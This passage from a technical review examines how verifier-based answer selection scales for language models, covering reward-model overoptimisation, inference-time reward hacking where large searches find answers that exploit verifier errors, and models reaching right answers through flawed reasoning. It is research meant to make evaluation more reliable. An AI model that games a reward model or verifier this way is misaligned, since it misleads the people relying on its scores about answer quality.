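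The results for right-or-wrong answers and for graded ones are therefore compatible. Dorner and colleagues' guarantee that accuracy won't decline holds only if the curve is concave, and the experiments that found declines used verifiers whose top scores were misleading. The guarantee also covers only correctness. A verifier may accurately rank programs by whether they work and still prefer longer ones, so larger samples would yield working programs that are harder to read.

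The theory also shows which errors are dangerous. Suppose a verifier's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and quality can't exceed some maximum.

| Errors in the score | Quality of the selected answer as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normally distributed | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace, with more frequent large errors | Levels off below the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed, with occasional enormous errors | Returns to that of a random answer |
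| Normally distributed, but largest for bad answers | Can end up worse than that of a random answer |

When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score almost always comes from a very large error and is almost no evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues confirmed these patterns in simulations of up to 512 samples. For one slightly heavy-tailed distribution, quality was still rising at 512 samples, although the theory implies it must eventually fall back to the average.

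Much of the research on graded quality follows a 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used one reward model, the gold model, as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They then selected answers by proxy score and measured their quality with the gold model. As selection became stronger, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, which they called overoptimisation. For best-of-n, they found that the gain in gold score roughly followed

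d(α − βd),

where α and β are numbers fitted to each proxy model. The variable d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has shifted the distribution of answers away from the policy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance.

Researchers usually took the KL divergence for best-of-n to be log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that this is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, but the expression gives 3.6 for n = 100. If every possible answer is very unlikely, the expression is close to the true value.

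If the bound is close, d grows very slowly, from about 1.9 for 100 samples to 2.4 for 1,000 and 2.9 for 10,000. If the gold score peaks at 100 samples, then according to Gao and colleagues' curve, 92% of the gain would remain at 1,000 samples and 74% at 10,000, and all of it would be lost at about five million. This decline is much slower than in the example with normally distributed scores, so overoptimised verifiers may not all fail in the same way.

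A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of finding a rare answer that exploits the verifier depends on how often the policy produces it and on the number of draws. If one answer in 1,000 gets the top score without deserving it, best-of-10 returns such an answer 1% of the time and best-of-1,000 63% of the time.

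A verifier with a low average error can still fail when n is large. A scoring error on one answer out of 1,000 barely changes the average, but a large enough search will probably find that answer. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They credit Huang and colleagues (2025) with a proof that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when n is large. Dorner and colleagues mention bounds from the same work, derived from the average squared error of the verifier's scores.

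More samples can also do harm even when accuracy isn't falling, if the system may return nothing and a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues found this for programs that pass incomplete tests. The problem doesn't arise in the same way with best-of-n, because it always returns an answer, so any rise in its accuracy means fewer wrong answers.

### Remedies

Best-of-n always picks the answer with the highest score. Soft best-of-n picks among the n answers at random, giving an answer with score s a probability proportional to exp(λs), so answers with higher scores are more likely to be picked. If λ is zero, every answer has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian and colleagues found that soft best-of-n helps most when the reward model is poor.

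Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, a procedure that calculates the best λ from a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. It can also choose n for ordinary best-of-n. They tested it with a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, using a gold reward model, small proxy models and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where overoptimisation occurred, the chosen settings reached the peak true reward and avoided the decline. In a separate simulation where only the top 5% of proxy scores were misleading, hedging improved the average true reward by 10% over ordinary best-of-n from about 50 samples onwards.

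HedgeTune looks for the point where the quality curve stops rising. Khalaf and colleagues justify this with a theorem that the curve has at most one peak or trough for any bounded measure of quality, but the theorem is too strong. Suppose an answer is good only if its score lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles or in the top 1%. A single answer is then good 21% of the time, best-of-2 gives 22%, best-of-8 gives 9% and best-of-100 gives 63%. This curve has both a peak and a trough, which is consistent with Gui and colleagues' theorem because quality rises, falls and rises again as the score increases. Comparing the whole range of settings is therefore safer than stopping at the first point where the curve flattens.

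Another remedy, pessimism, lowers the scores of answers that the reward model is likely to misjudge. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers to GSM8K training questions. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. They also tried selecting answers by the network's error alone.

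| Accuracy with 512 samples | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline but didn't remove it. On GSM8K, accuracy with the penalty still fell by 1.5 points from its peak of 82.6%. On the other two benchmarks, users would have done better to ignore the reward model. The penalty measures how familiar an answer looks, and Yu and colleagues' examples show that it favours answers in the expected format. It might therefore work less well where a correct answer has to be unusual, as in research or difficult programming.

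In an established version of the method, the predictor learns to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's internal activity. This version helped much less. Making the predictor more accurate didn't help, because a very accurate predictor also makes small errors on unusual answers and so fails to flag them.

Two other methods combine scores with voting. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) describes a method that forms many small random subsets of the answers, takes the highest-scoring answer in each, and returns the final answer that wins most often. It significantly outperformed best-of-n in 25 of 30 tests. The method in *Best-of-Majority* (2025) first discards answers that occur rarely and then selects by score. Both make it harder for an answer that appears only once to win, whether it is overrated or correct, and finding rare correct answers is the main reason to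 draw thousands of samples.

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer samples. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives two rules for choosing n from a list of candidates. The first is to use the n with the highest estimated quality, which is the right choice given enough data but can be worse than a single answer when the estimates are noisy. The second is to use the n with the highest lower confidence bound on its improvement over a single answer, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero. Suppose that 16 samples improve accuracy by an estimated 6 points, give or take 2, and 256 samples improve it by 7 points, give or take 5. The second rule gives n = 16, because its lower bound is 4 points, compared with 2 points for n = 256.

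Unlike these rules, the one Yano and colleagues propose needs no information about true quality. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers, and stops sampling near the estimated crossover. This could fail if the scores fall into two groups because long answers score higher than short ones. The rule would then treat the long answers as the right ones.

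### What to measure for a given verifier

To predict whether more samples will help, a user needs to know how often the verifier's highest-scoring answers are right. A single figure such as the AUROC averages over all scores, including the many that best-of-n never selects. Gui and colleagues found that an AUROC-like measure could reach 0.83 in a simulation where quality still declined.

A user considering 1,000 samples per question could draw 10,000 answers to each of 200 test questions and rank each question's answers by score. They would then check the ten highest-scoring answers to each question (the top 0.1%) and a few from the rest of the top 1% and the rest of the top 10%. That takes a few thousand checks instead of two million. If the share of right answers keeps rising towards the top, more samples should help. If it levels off, so will accuracy, and if it falls, fewer samples should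 work better.

The checks have to use a better standard than the verifier itself, such as reference answers or expert review. The user should also choose the number of samples on half of the questions and test that choice on the other half, as Gui and colleagues did, because a chance dip among a few top answers can look like a real decline. In their tests, measuring the top scores was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a limit on n would help, so the extra work may not always be worthwhile.

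The result applies only to the policy and type of question tested, and it doesn't extend far beyond the number of answers drawn. A flaw that affects one answer in a million would almost certainly not show up among 10,000 answers to a question, but it could determine which answer is chosen from ten million.

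## Whether checking answers is easier than producing them

Outside the few fields with proof checkers or thorough tests, the verifier is usually another language model, which costs money to run. The same money could buy more answers from the policy, and a majority vote over them needs no verifier. A model verifier is therefore worth paying for only if judging an answer is more reliable than writing one, or much cheaper.

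Many people assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Solving a hard sudoku can take an hour, but checking the completed grid takes a minute, because each row, column and box has to contain every number once. A reader can follow a proof they would never have found. Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in the class called NP, but most researchers believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. Nobody has proved this, though. The theory also concerns how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, so we can't use it to predict whether a particular language model makes fewer mistakes when it checks a small puzzle than when it solves one.

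The assumption that checking is easier is less plausible for facts. Someone who doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't check a proposed date by reasoning about it. On matters of taste, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) note in *The Future of Facts* that people recognise great prose they couldn't write, and that models sometimes prefer a stronger model's writing to their own. But there is no objective standard for deciding whether such a preference is right.

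### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the assumption measurable in *Mind the Gap*. They sample many answers, have a verifier score them, and keep those that score above a threshold. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. For each question, the relative gap is this difference divided by the share of answers that were wrong, which is the largest possible gain in accuracy.

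Both follow from Bayes' rule. As before, let π be the chance that one answer is right, T the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and F the share of wrong ones. On a single question,

gap = π(1 − π)(T − F) / (πT + (1 − π)F),

relative gap = π(T − F) / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Suppose the policy is right 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The kept answers are then right 52% of the time, so the gap is about 12 points and the relative gap is 19%. If the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, both gaps are zero.

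Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question in GSM8K and MATH from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had each model check its own answers. Almost no method of checking helped the smallest models. When the models reasoned before scoring an answer from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation spent on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, apparently in proportion to the logarithm of that computation. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

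This is weaker evidence of better checking than it seems, because the relative gap rises with the policy's accuracy even if the verifier doesn't improve. If the verifier in the example keeps its error rates while the policy's accuracy rises from 40% to 90%, the relative gap rises from 19% to 35%, and the absolute gap falls from 12 points to under 4.

Another experiment by Song and colleagues avoids this problem by changing the generator and the verifier separately. The gap grew when they used larger verifiers on the same answers, which does show that larger models check better. It shrank when they used larger generators with the same verifier. They attribute this to stronger models making errors that are harder to detect, though stronger models also leave less room for improvement.

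They also tested trivia questions from a dataset called Natural Questions, where checking an answer seems about as hard as producing one, and 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles, where checking seems much easier. The table shows the results for Qwen2 models, using the better of two thresholds for the trivia questions.

| Model size (parameters) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
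|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Checking barely helped models of any size on trivia. It nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy on sudoku but did not help the smaller ones, even though the rules for checking a grid are simple. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pretraining data included plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudokus. A model may therefore be unable to check answers to a task even when checking them is easy in principle.

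### Facts and shared errors

Despite the trivia result, models can sometimes confirm facts they can't produce. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the old ones much faster than the ability to confirm them.

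Leading models behave similarly with facts that appear only rarely in their training data. Asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When Davidson and colleagues proposed a score, the model accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, filtering out those it rejected would raise the accuracy of the remaining answers from 50% to 87%.

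That is very different from the gap of under one point on trivia. The two studies used different models and questions, but the source of the wrong answers probably matters more. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes. A model that recalls the wrong score will give it as an answer and then judge it correct.

A test with the Billboard music charts supports this explanation. The models accepted a false claim about a song's position more often when the song had held that position a week earlier or later than when it was a random song from the top ten. Models have trouble rejecting plausible memories, and most of their own errors are of this kind.

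Using a different model as the verifier helps only if it makes different errors. On questions about daily closing prices of the S&P 500, an index of American shares, models from OpenAI and Google were both right more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same questions over twice as often as chance would predict. Longer reasoning left accuracy on factual questions about the same, both for producing answers and for checking them.

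### A majority vote at the same cost

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) tested how well a model could check its own answers when given a very large amount of compute. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 answers to each question and checked each answer up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the answer as a theorem with supporting lemmas and then looked for errors. If the top three candidates had nearly equal scores but disagreed on the final answer, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

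The table shows how many questions each method answered correctly. In one version, the much cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash did the checking.

| Method | AIME (of 15) | MATH (of 500) | LiveBench Math (of 200) | LiveBench Reasoning (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Vote over 200 answers | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Vote over 1,000 answers | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| 200 answers, checked by Flash | 7 | 456 | 119 | 84 |
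| 200 answers, checked by Pro | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

Checking by Pro did best on all four sets, but the full procedure would use about 130 million tokens (fragments of text) per AIME question, which would cost $650 at the prices of the time. Dropping weak candidates after ten checks reduced the cost to about $200.

The version with Flash allows a fairer comparison, because Zhao and colleagues estimate that it costs about as much as a vote over 500 answers. It did clearly better than the vote over 1,000 answers on the reasoning puzzles, slightly worse on MATH and about the same on LiveBench Math. It was also ahead by four questions on AIME, but with only 15 questions, that lead is weak evidence.

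Paying for more answers wouldn't have improved the vote on AIME, where 10,000 answers gave the same accuracy as 50. On one problem, the vote returned "1" because 124 of the 200 answers were "1", while the correct answer, "601", appeared only once. The correct solution scored an average of 0.98 on the checks, compared with 0.76 for the best wrong answer.

Zhao and colleagues also looked at just the questions with at least one correct candidate. Accuracy on these questions rose with the number of candidates, even though having more candidates should make choosing harder. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also well argued, and so easier to verify.

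The details of the checking mattered too. Without the pairwise comparisons, Pro solved 457 of the MATH problems, fewer than the vote did. Without the rewriting step, the checks rejected 11% of correct AIME solutions instead of 7%, and accepted 12% of wrong ones instead of 7%.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, studied the cost directly. If a check is λ times as long as an answer, then S answers with V checks each cost as much as

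S(1 + λV)

answers without checks. Their fine-tuned verifiers wrote checks about twice as long as the answers, so eight answers with 32 checks each cost as much as 520 answers. Earlier studies had compared methods at equal numbers of answers, which makes checking look like a bargain. By that measure, checking matched the vote with a quarter as many answers. With the checks included in the cost, it needed eight times as much computation.

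| Policy and task | Computation needed to match the best vote | Improvement over the best vote | Computation needed for that improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B on MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B on MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B on AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Each model checked its own answers. The two smallest were first trained to check answers on examples that GPT-4o wrote with the reference solutions in view, so some of their skill at checking came from outside the models. For Llama-3.1-8B, this training cut the computation needed to reach a given accuracy by a factor of up to 16, compared with only prompting the model to check.

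The two studies are consistent once we account for the amount of computation available. On MATH, the vote stopped improving at about 128 answers. Below that point, another answer was a better use of computation than another check, and above it only checks could still help. Checks helped most on hard questions, where the right answer is more often in a minority. On the hardest MATH problems, Singhi and colleagues found a relative improvement of up to 30% over the vote. On AIME 2024, checking nearly doubled the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B but used 256 times the computation.

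They also worked out how to divide a budget between answers and checks. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of answers grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per answer as the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split would be about 3.7 times as many answers and 2.5 times as many checks per answer.

### Cheaper verifiers

All of these verifiers were generative, meaning they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A discriminative verifier reads the answer once and outputs a score. This takes far less compute, because a model can read a whole text in one pass but needs a separate pass for each token it writes.

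Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared discriminative and generative verifiers at equal computation. A DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters wrote the answers. They trained a discriminative verifier with 1.5 billion parameters on answers from ten models, with each answer labelled right or wrong. Scoring 32 answers to an AIME question with this verifier added 2% to the computation used to write them. One round of checks by Heimdall, a generative verifier as large as the DeepSeek model, added more than 150%.

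| Method, with 32 answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at random | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Vote weighted by score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Average score, with a penalty for rare answers | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

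The low-compute verifier was worse than the vote on all three mathematics sets when used alone, but combining it with the vote beat the vote on every set and added less compute than generating one more answer. The gains are small, and the 2.5-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to less than one of its 30 questions. Still, they came at nearly equal compute, which the generative verifiers in the study by Singhi and colleagues achieved only with very large compute budgets.

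With two checks per answer, the generative verifier overtook the combined method on AIME 2025 at a budget equivalent to generating about 35 answers. At half that budget or less, the combined method led by 2.5 to 6.1 points. Montgomery and colleagues explain that the discriminative method leaves nearly the whole budget for generating answers, which raises coverage.

Verification can take even less computation. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) introduces a verifier with only about two million parameters that reads the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while writing, instead of the answer's text. When choosing among eight answers, it matched or beat a text verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of policy and benchmark. A text verifier with seven billion parameters remained better on the harder mathematics.

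These results suggest that a policy's internal state contains information about whether its answer is right, even when the policy goes on to give a wrong one. But Li and Zhu's verifier had to learn from labelled answers how to read that information. Although the verifier takes little compute to run, it first needs those labels, which a user in a new field may not have.

Another option is to combine several weak verifiers, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues do in Weaver. Song and colleagues tried a simple version with Qwen2-72B, keeping only answers that passed three different kinds of check. The combined checks produced a gap of 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 for each check alone. The improvement depends on the verifiers making different mistakes, and the eight judges in Iyengar's panel often made the same ones. Each extra verifier also costs money that could have paid for a larger vote.

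### Longer checks and harder errors

By 2025, language models made so few errors on common mathematics benchmarks that verifiers had little to catch. GPT-5 Pro, for example, scored over 96.5% on AIME 2024. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore built a harder test, *Hard2Verify*. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which asked for more than a short final answer. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked a step wrong if it lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

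The main measure, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of correct steps that a verifier accepts and the percentage of wrong steps that it catches. A verifier that accepts everything scores 0, and weak verifiers came close to accepting everything. GPT-4.1's results imply that it accepted 98% of the correct steps but caught only 14% of the wrong ones.

Longer checks helped a lot. Moving from the low reasoning setting to the high one raised the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9, and that of the larger gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6. But the majority verdict of 4 to 16 low-effort checks by gpt-oss-20B scored about the same as a single one. Pandit and colleagues suggest that each step needs careful thought, which several rushed judgements can't replace. The result also fits Buvanesh and colleagues' finding that repetition removes random errors but leaves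 consistent ones.

Repeated checks did help in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, possibly because the researchers averaged the verdicts. A solution that passed 98% of its checks therefore beat one that passed 76%, whereas a majority verdict would have accepted both. The length of each check, around 13,000 tokens, may also have helped.

How easily errors were caught also depended on which model had made them. The three models that wrote solutions also served as verifiers, and all three caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest solver of the three, with 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so Gemini was worse at catching its own errors than those of the other two models. Solving ability doesn't fully explain these differences, because GPT-5 wrote more entirely correct solutions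 than Gemini, yet its errors were easier to catch.

Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps each model got right with the share it judged correctly in its own solutions. The second was higher on nearly all problems, which they take as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But the comparison is biased toward verification. A verifier that accepts every step is wrong only about the incorrect ones, so its score equals the share of steps that are right. If it catches even one error without rejecting any correct steps, its score is higher and verification looks easier.

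### Verifier strength in programming

Programming allows a cleaner experiment, because researchers can weaken a verifier by removing tests. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) did this with 28 LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in 512 attempts, but less than 70% of the time. The seven verifiers were one that accepted every program, three that rejected about 25%, 50% and 75% of the wrong ones, and three that used the benchmark's public tests, its private tests, or both. Each method submitted eight programs per problem, and its score was the share of its accepted programs that passed all the tests.

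Rejection sampling did steadily worse as the verifier weakened, and drawing more programs helped mainly when the verifier was strong. Under the Bayes' rule ceiling described earlier, a verifier that accepts every correct program has accepted programs that are correct this often:

| Wrong programs rejected | Policy right 50% of the time | Policy right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
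| 25% | 57% | 13% |
| 50% | 67% | 18% |
| 75% | 80% | 31% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Rejecting three-quarters of the wrong programs took only one or two well-chosen tests per problem, while the full set had about 40.

The study also included a form of majority vote for programs. It runs all the programs on the same inputs, groups them by how often their outputs agree, and picks a program from the largest group. This needs test inputs but no correct outputs. It worked well when the correct programs formed the largest group, which was true of 10 of the 28 problems. It did much worse when they formed the second-largest group, and failed when they ranked third or lower. Weak verifiers hurt this method too, because Yoshiyama and colleagues held the vote only after discarding the programs that failed the verifier.

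The verifier's strength and the problem's difficulty therefore have to be considered together. On the nine hardest problems, which Qwen3-8B solved at most 10% of the time, a strong verifier could still find a rare correct program. With a weak verifier, neither checking nor voting was likely to find one. Tests of one eight-billion-parameter model on 28 problems can't establish where the limits lie for leading models, but better models will also meet problems that they rarely solve.

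### How to test a new task

Checking is most likely to help when an answer contains something to examine, such as a completed grid, a program or a detailed proof, and when wrong answers often outvote the right one. It is unlikely to help when the answer is a remembered fact, or when voting still improves with each extra sample. Many tasks fall in between. A legal question, for example, may depend partly on an argument that a verifier can follow and partly on whether the cited case exists.

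To test whether checking answers is easier than producing them on a new task, a developer could take several hundred questions with trusted answers and fix a compute budget for each question. Suppose the budget covers 96 answers, and a check is as long as an answer. The developer would compare a vote over 96 answers with 48 answers checked once, 32 checked twice and 12 checked seven times. If a scoring model that uses little compute is available, the comparison should include a vote weighted by its scores. It should also include the verifier's accuracy when it answers alone with the same budget, which is the baseline for the Selection Increment.

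Checking is worthwhile if some division of the budget between producing and checking answers clearly beats the vote on questions not used to choose that division. If two methods get different results on 10% of questions, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points with 400 questions, so a 3-point difference would be barely convincing. Many published differences are smaller or come from far fewer questions.

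The wrong answers in the test must come from the policy the developer will use. GPT-5.4's success at rejecting false basketball scores shows how misleading a test with supplied errors could be. The developer should also repeat the test after upgrading the policy, since a verifier that caught the old model's mistakes may miss the new one's.

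## Whether checking each step of the reasoning helps

A process verifier scores every step of a solution, where a step is usually a line or paragraph of the model's written reasoning. This could help in two ways. First, a verifier that finds an invalid step can reject a solution that reached the right answer by luck, so the remaining answers are better evidence of how the policy reasons. Second, it can score unfinished solutions and so steer the policy away from mistakes as it writes. In practice, the usual evaluation scores barely reflect the first benefit, and the second can disappear when the budget is large.

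### Training labels and step scores

The historical case for step checking comes from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023). The researchers had people label the steps of model-written solutions to MATH problems as correct, incorrect or neutral. They trained a process verifier on these labels, about 800,000 of them, and released the dataset as PRM800K. The verifier picked a right answer 78% of the time when choosing among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, compared with 72% for an outcome reward model and 70% for a majority vote.

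Human labels are expensive, so many later researchers estimated step labels by having a model complete partial solutions. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Alibaba did this. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a model finish it eight times, and counted how many completions reached the reference answer. The step's label can be the share that succeeded, or "correct" if at least one did. This takes a lot of computation but no human judgement beyond the reference answer.

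Completions measure how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a given step, which can differ from whether the step is correct. Suppose a step is labeled "correct" when at least one of eight completions succeeds. If the step contains an error but the model corrects it in 20% of completions, the step will still be labeled "correct" 83% of the time. On a hard problem, the model might succeed only 10% of the time from a correct step. All eight completions will then fail 43% of the time, and the step will be labeled "incorrect".

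Ranking finished solutions requires reducing a process verifier's step scores to one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores or took the lowest, and another option is to use only the last score. These methods can give very different results. Suppose a verifier trained on completions scores the four steps of a correct solution 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, because the problem was hard at first and the policy gradually solved it. The product is 0.09 and the minimum is 0.2, although the last score is 1.0. Each score estimates the chance of eventual success, so multiplying them counts the early difficulty several times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for verifiers trained on completions. The product and the minimum worked better for verifiers trained on labels from people or from a language-model judge, where a score is closer to the probability that one step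 is correct.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checking each step may help because a right answer can come from unsound reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions whose final answers matched the reference and ignore slips that didn't affect the result. One problem asked for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if the quadratic ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. The model assumed that the quadratic equals 1 at both ends and −1 in the middle, which gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and the right answer, 17. It checked that this quadratic meets the condition but never showed that no other gives a larger value. In another solution, Llama-3.1-70B wrote seven headings describing calculations, did none of them, and gave the correct answer, 245.

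Such solutions were common enough to change the result of a comparison. Wang and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 90 AIME problems from two small models and used an outcome reward model to pick one answer to each problem.

| Policy | Right final answer | Flawed reasoning among those | Right and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 27.8% | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Oat-Zero | 30.0% | 25.9% | 22.2% |

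The second model gets more final answers right but produces one fewer sound solution. Flawed reasoning was more common on harder benchmarks, and model size alone did not determine how often it occurred. On AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter Instruct model had a lower rate of flawed reasoning than Llama-3.1-70B, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

As Wang and colleagues drew more samples, accuracy generally rose whether they counted all right answers or only sound solutions, but the gap between the two measures persisted, even when a process verifier guided the search. The gap was largest for coverage, or pass@N, which included many more right answers than best-of-n. A much larger share of those answers rested on flawed reasoning, so the advantage of pass@N shrank once people had read the solutions.

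*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) measured this at larger sample counts, using a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose training had rewarded only final answers. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, ordinary coverage kept rising with more samples. Coverage by solutions that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged sound levelled off near 64 samples, and at 1,024 it was 26.7%, about 31 points below ordinary coverage. Gemini rejected 93 of the 555 solutions that human graders judged sound and accepted 9 of the 304 they judged flawed. Accepting flawed solutions probably matters more at large sample counts, because a single accepted solution is enough to count a problem as solved.

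Larger models also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. The study collected 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with flawed reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with flawed reasoning. The study chose these questions to provoke such errors, so the rates should be lower on ordinary questions.

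These findings weaken the view that coverage measures ability the language model already has, at least when only the final answer is checked. A process verifier, which checks each step of the reasoning, should fix this problem if it detects the flawed steps.

### Why best-of-n overrates process verifiers

Researchers have mostly tested process verifiers by their best-of-n accuracy, which counts only final answers. Zhang and colleagues show that this test can rank verifiers in the wrong order. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on three kinds of step label and had each version choose the best of eight solutions to each question from seven benchmarks. They also tested each version on ProcessBench, where a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions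 and on sound ones.

| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The best verifier on one test is the worst on the other. The three verifiers differ little in best-of-8 accuracy, and a majority vote did better than all of them, at 66.2%. They differ widely on ProcessBench, where the verifier trained on human labels did best with less than a third of the data.

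The verifier trained on completions did especially poorly on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, it located the error in only 13% of flawed solutions and recognised 41% of correct ones, whereas the verifier trained on a judge's labels recognised 97%. This is what one would expect if completions on hard problems often fail even when they continue from correct steps.

Best-of-n rewards the wrong skill in a verifier because it counts a right answer as a success even when the derivation is invalid. A verifier that catches the error gives the solution a low score and may lose credit for the problem, while one that misses the error can still get credit. Zhang and colleagues tested how often verifiers catch such errors, using 521 ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps. Every process verifier they tested from other developers found the error in fewer than 30% of cases, averaged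 over four sources of problems. Their own verifier, trained on human labels, found it in 38%.

Choosing verifiers by their best-of-n scores also favors those that judge final answers instead of steps. Whether a solution's score is the product or the minimum of its step scores, the lowest-scoring step affects it most. For four of the published verifiers, that step was the last one in more than 40% of solutions, and the last step usually contains the answer. This may partly be because an early mistake often makes the final answer wrong too, but a verifier that was checking steps should have marked down the early mistake first.

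Zhang and colleagues then built better verifiers by keeping only the solutions for which the completions and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was, about 40% of the data. They trained verifiers in two sizes, which were the strongest published process verifiers of their time. The larger one can be compared with an outcome reward model of the same size.

| Verifier, 72 billion parameters | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
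|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 68.9% | 38.9 |
| Process verifier | 69.3% | 78.3 |

The process verifier was twice as good at finding errors but only 0.4 points better at picking answers. Lightman and colleagues found that a process reward model beat an outcome reward model by six points, but they used a different policy and a far larger pool of answers, so the two results don't conflict. Still, a verifier can evidently get a good best-of-n score with little skill at checking steps, so a good score is no evidence that the chosen solutions are sound.

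### Wrong steps that pass

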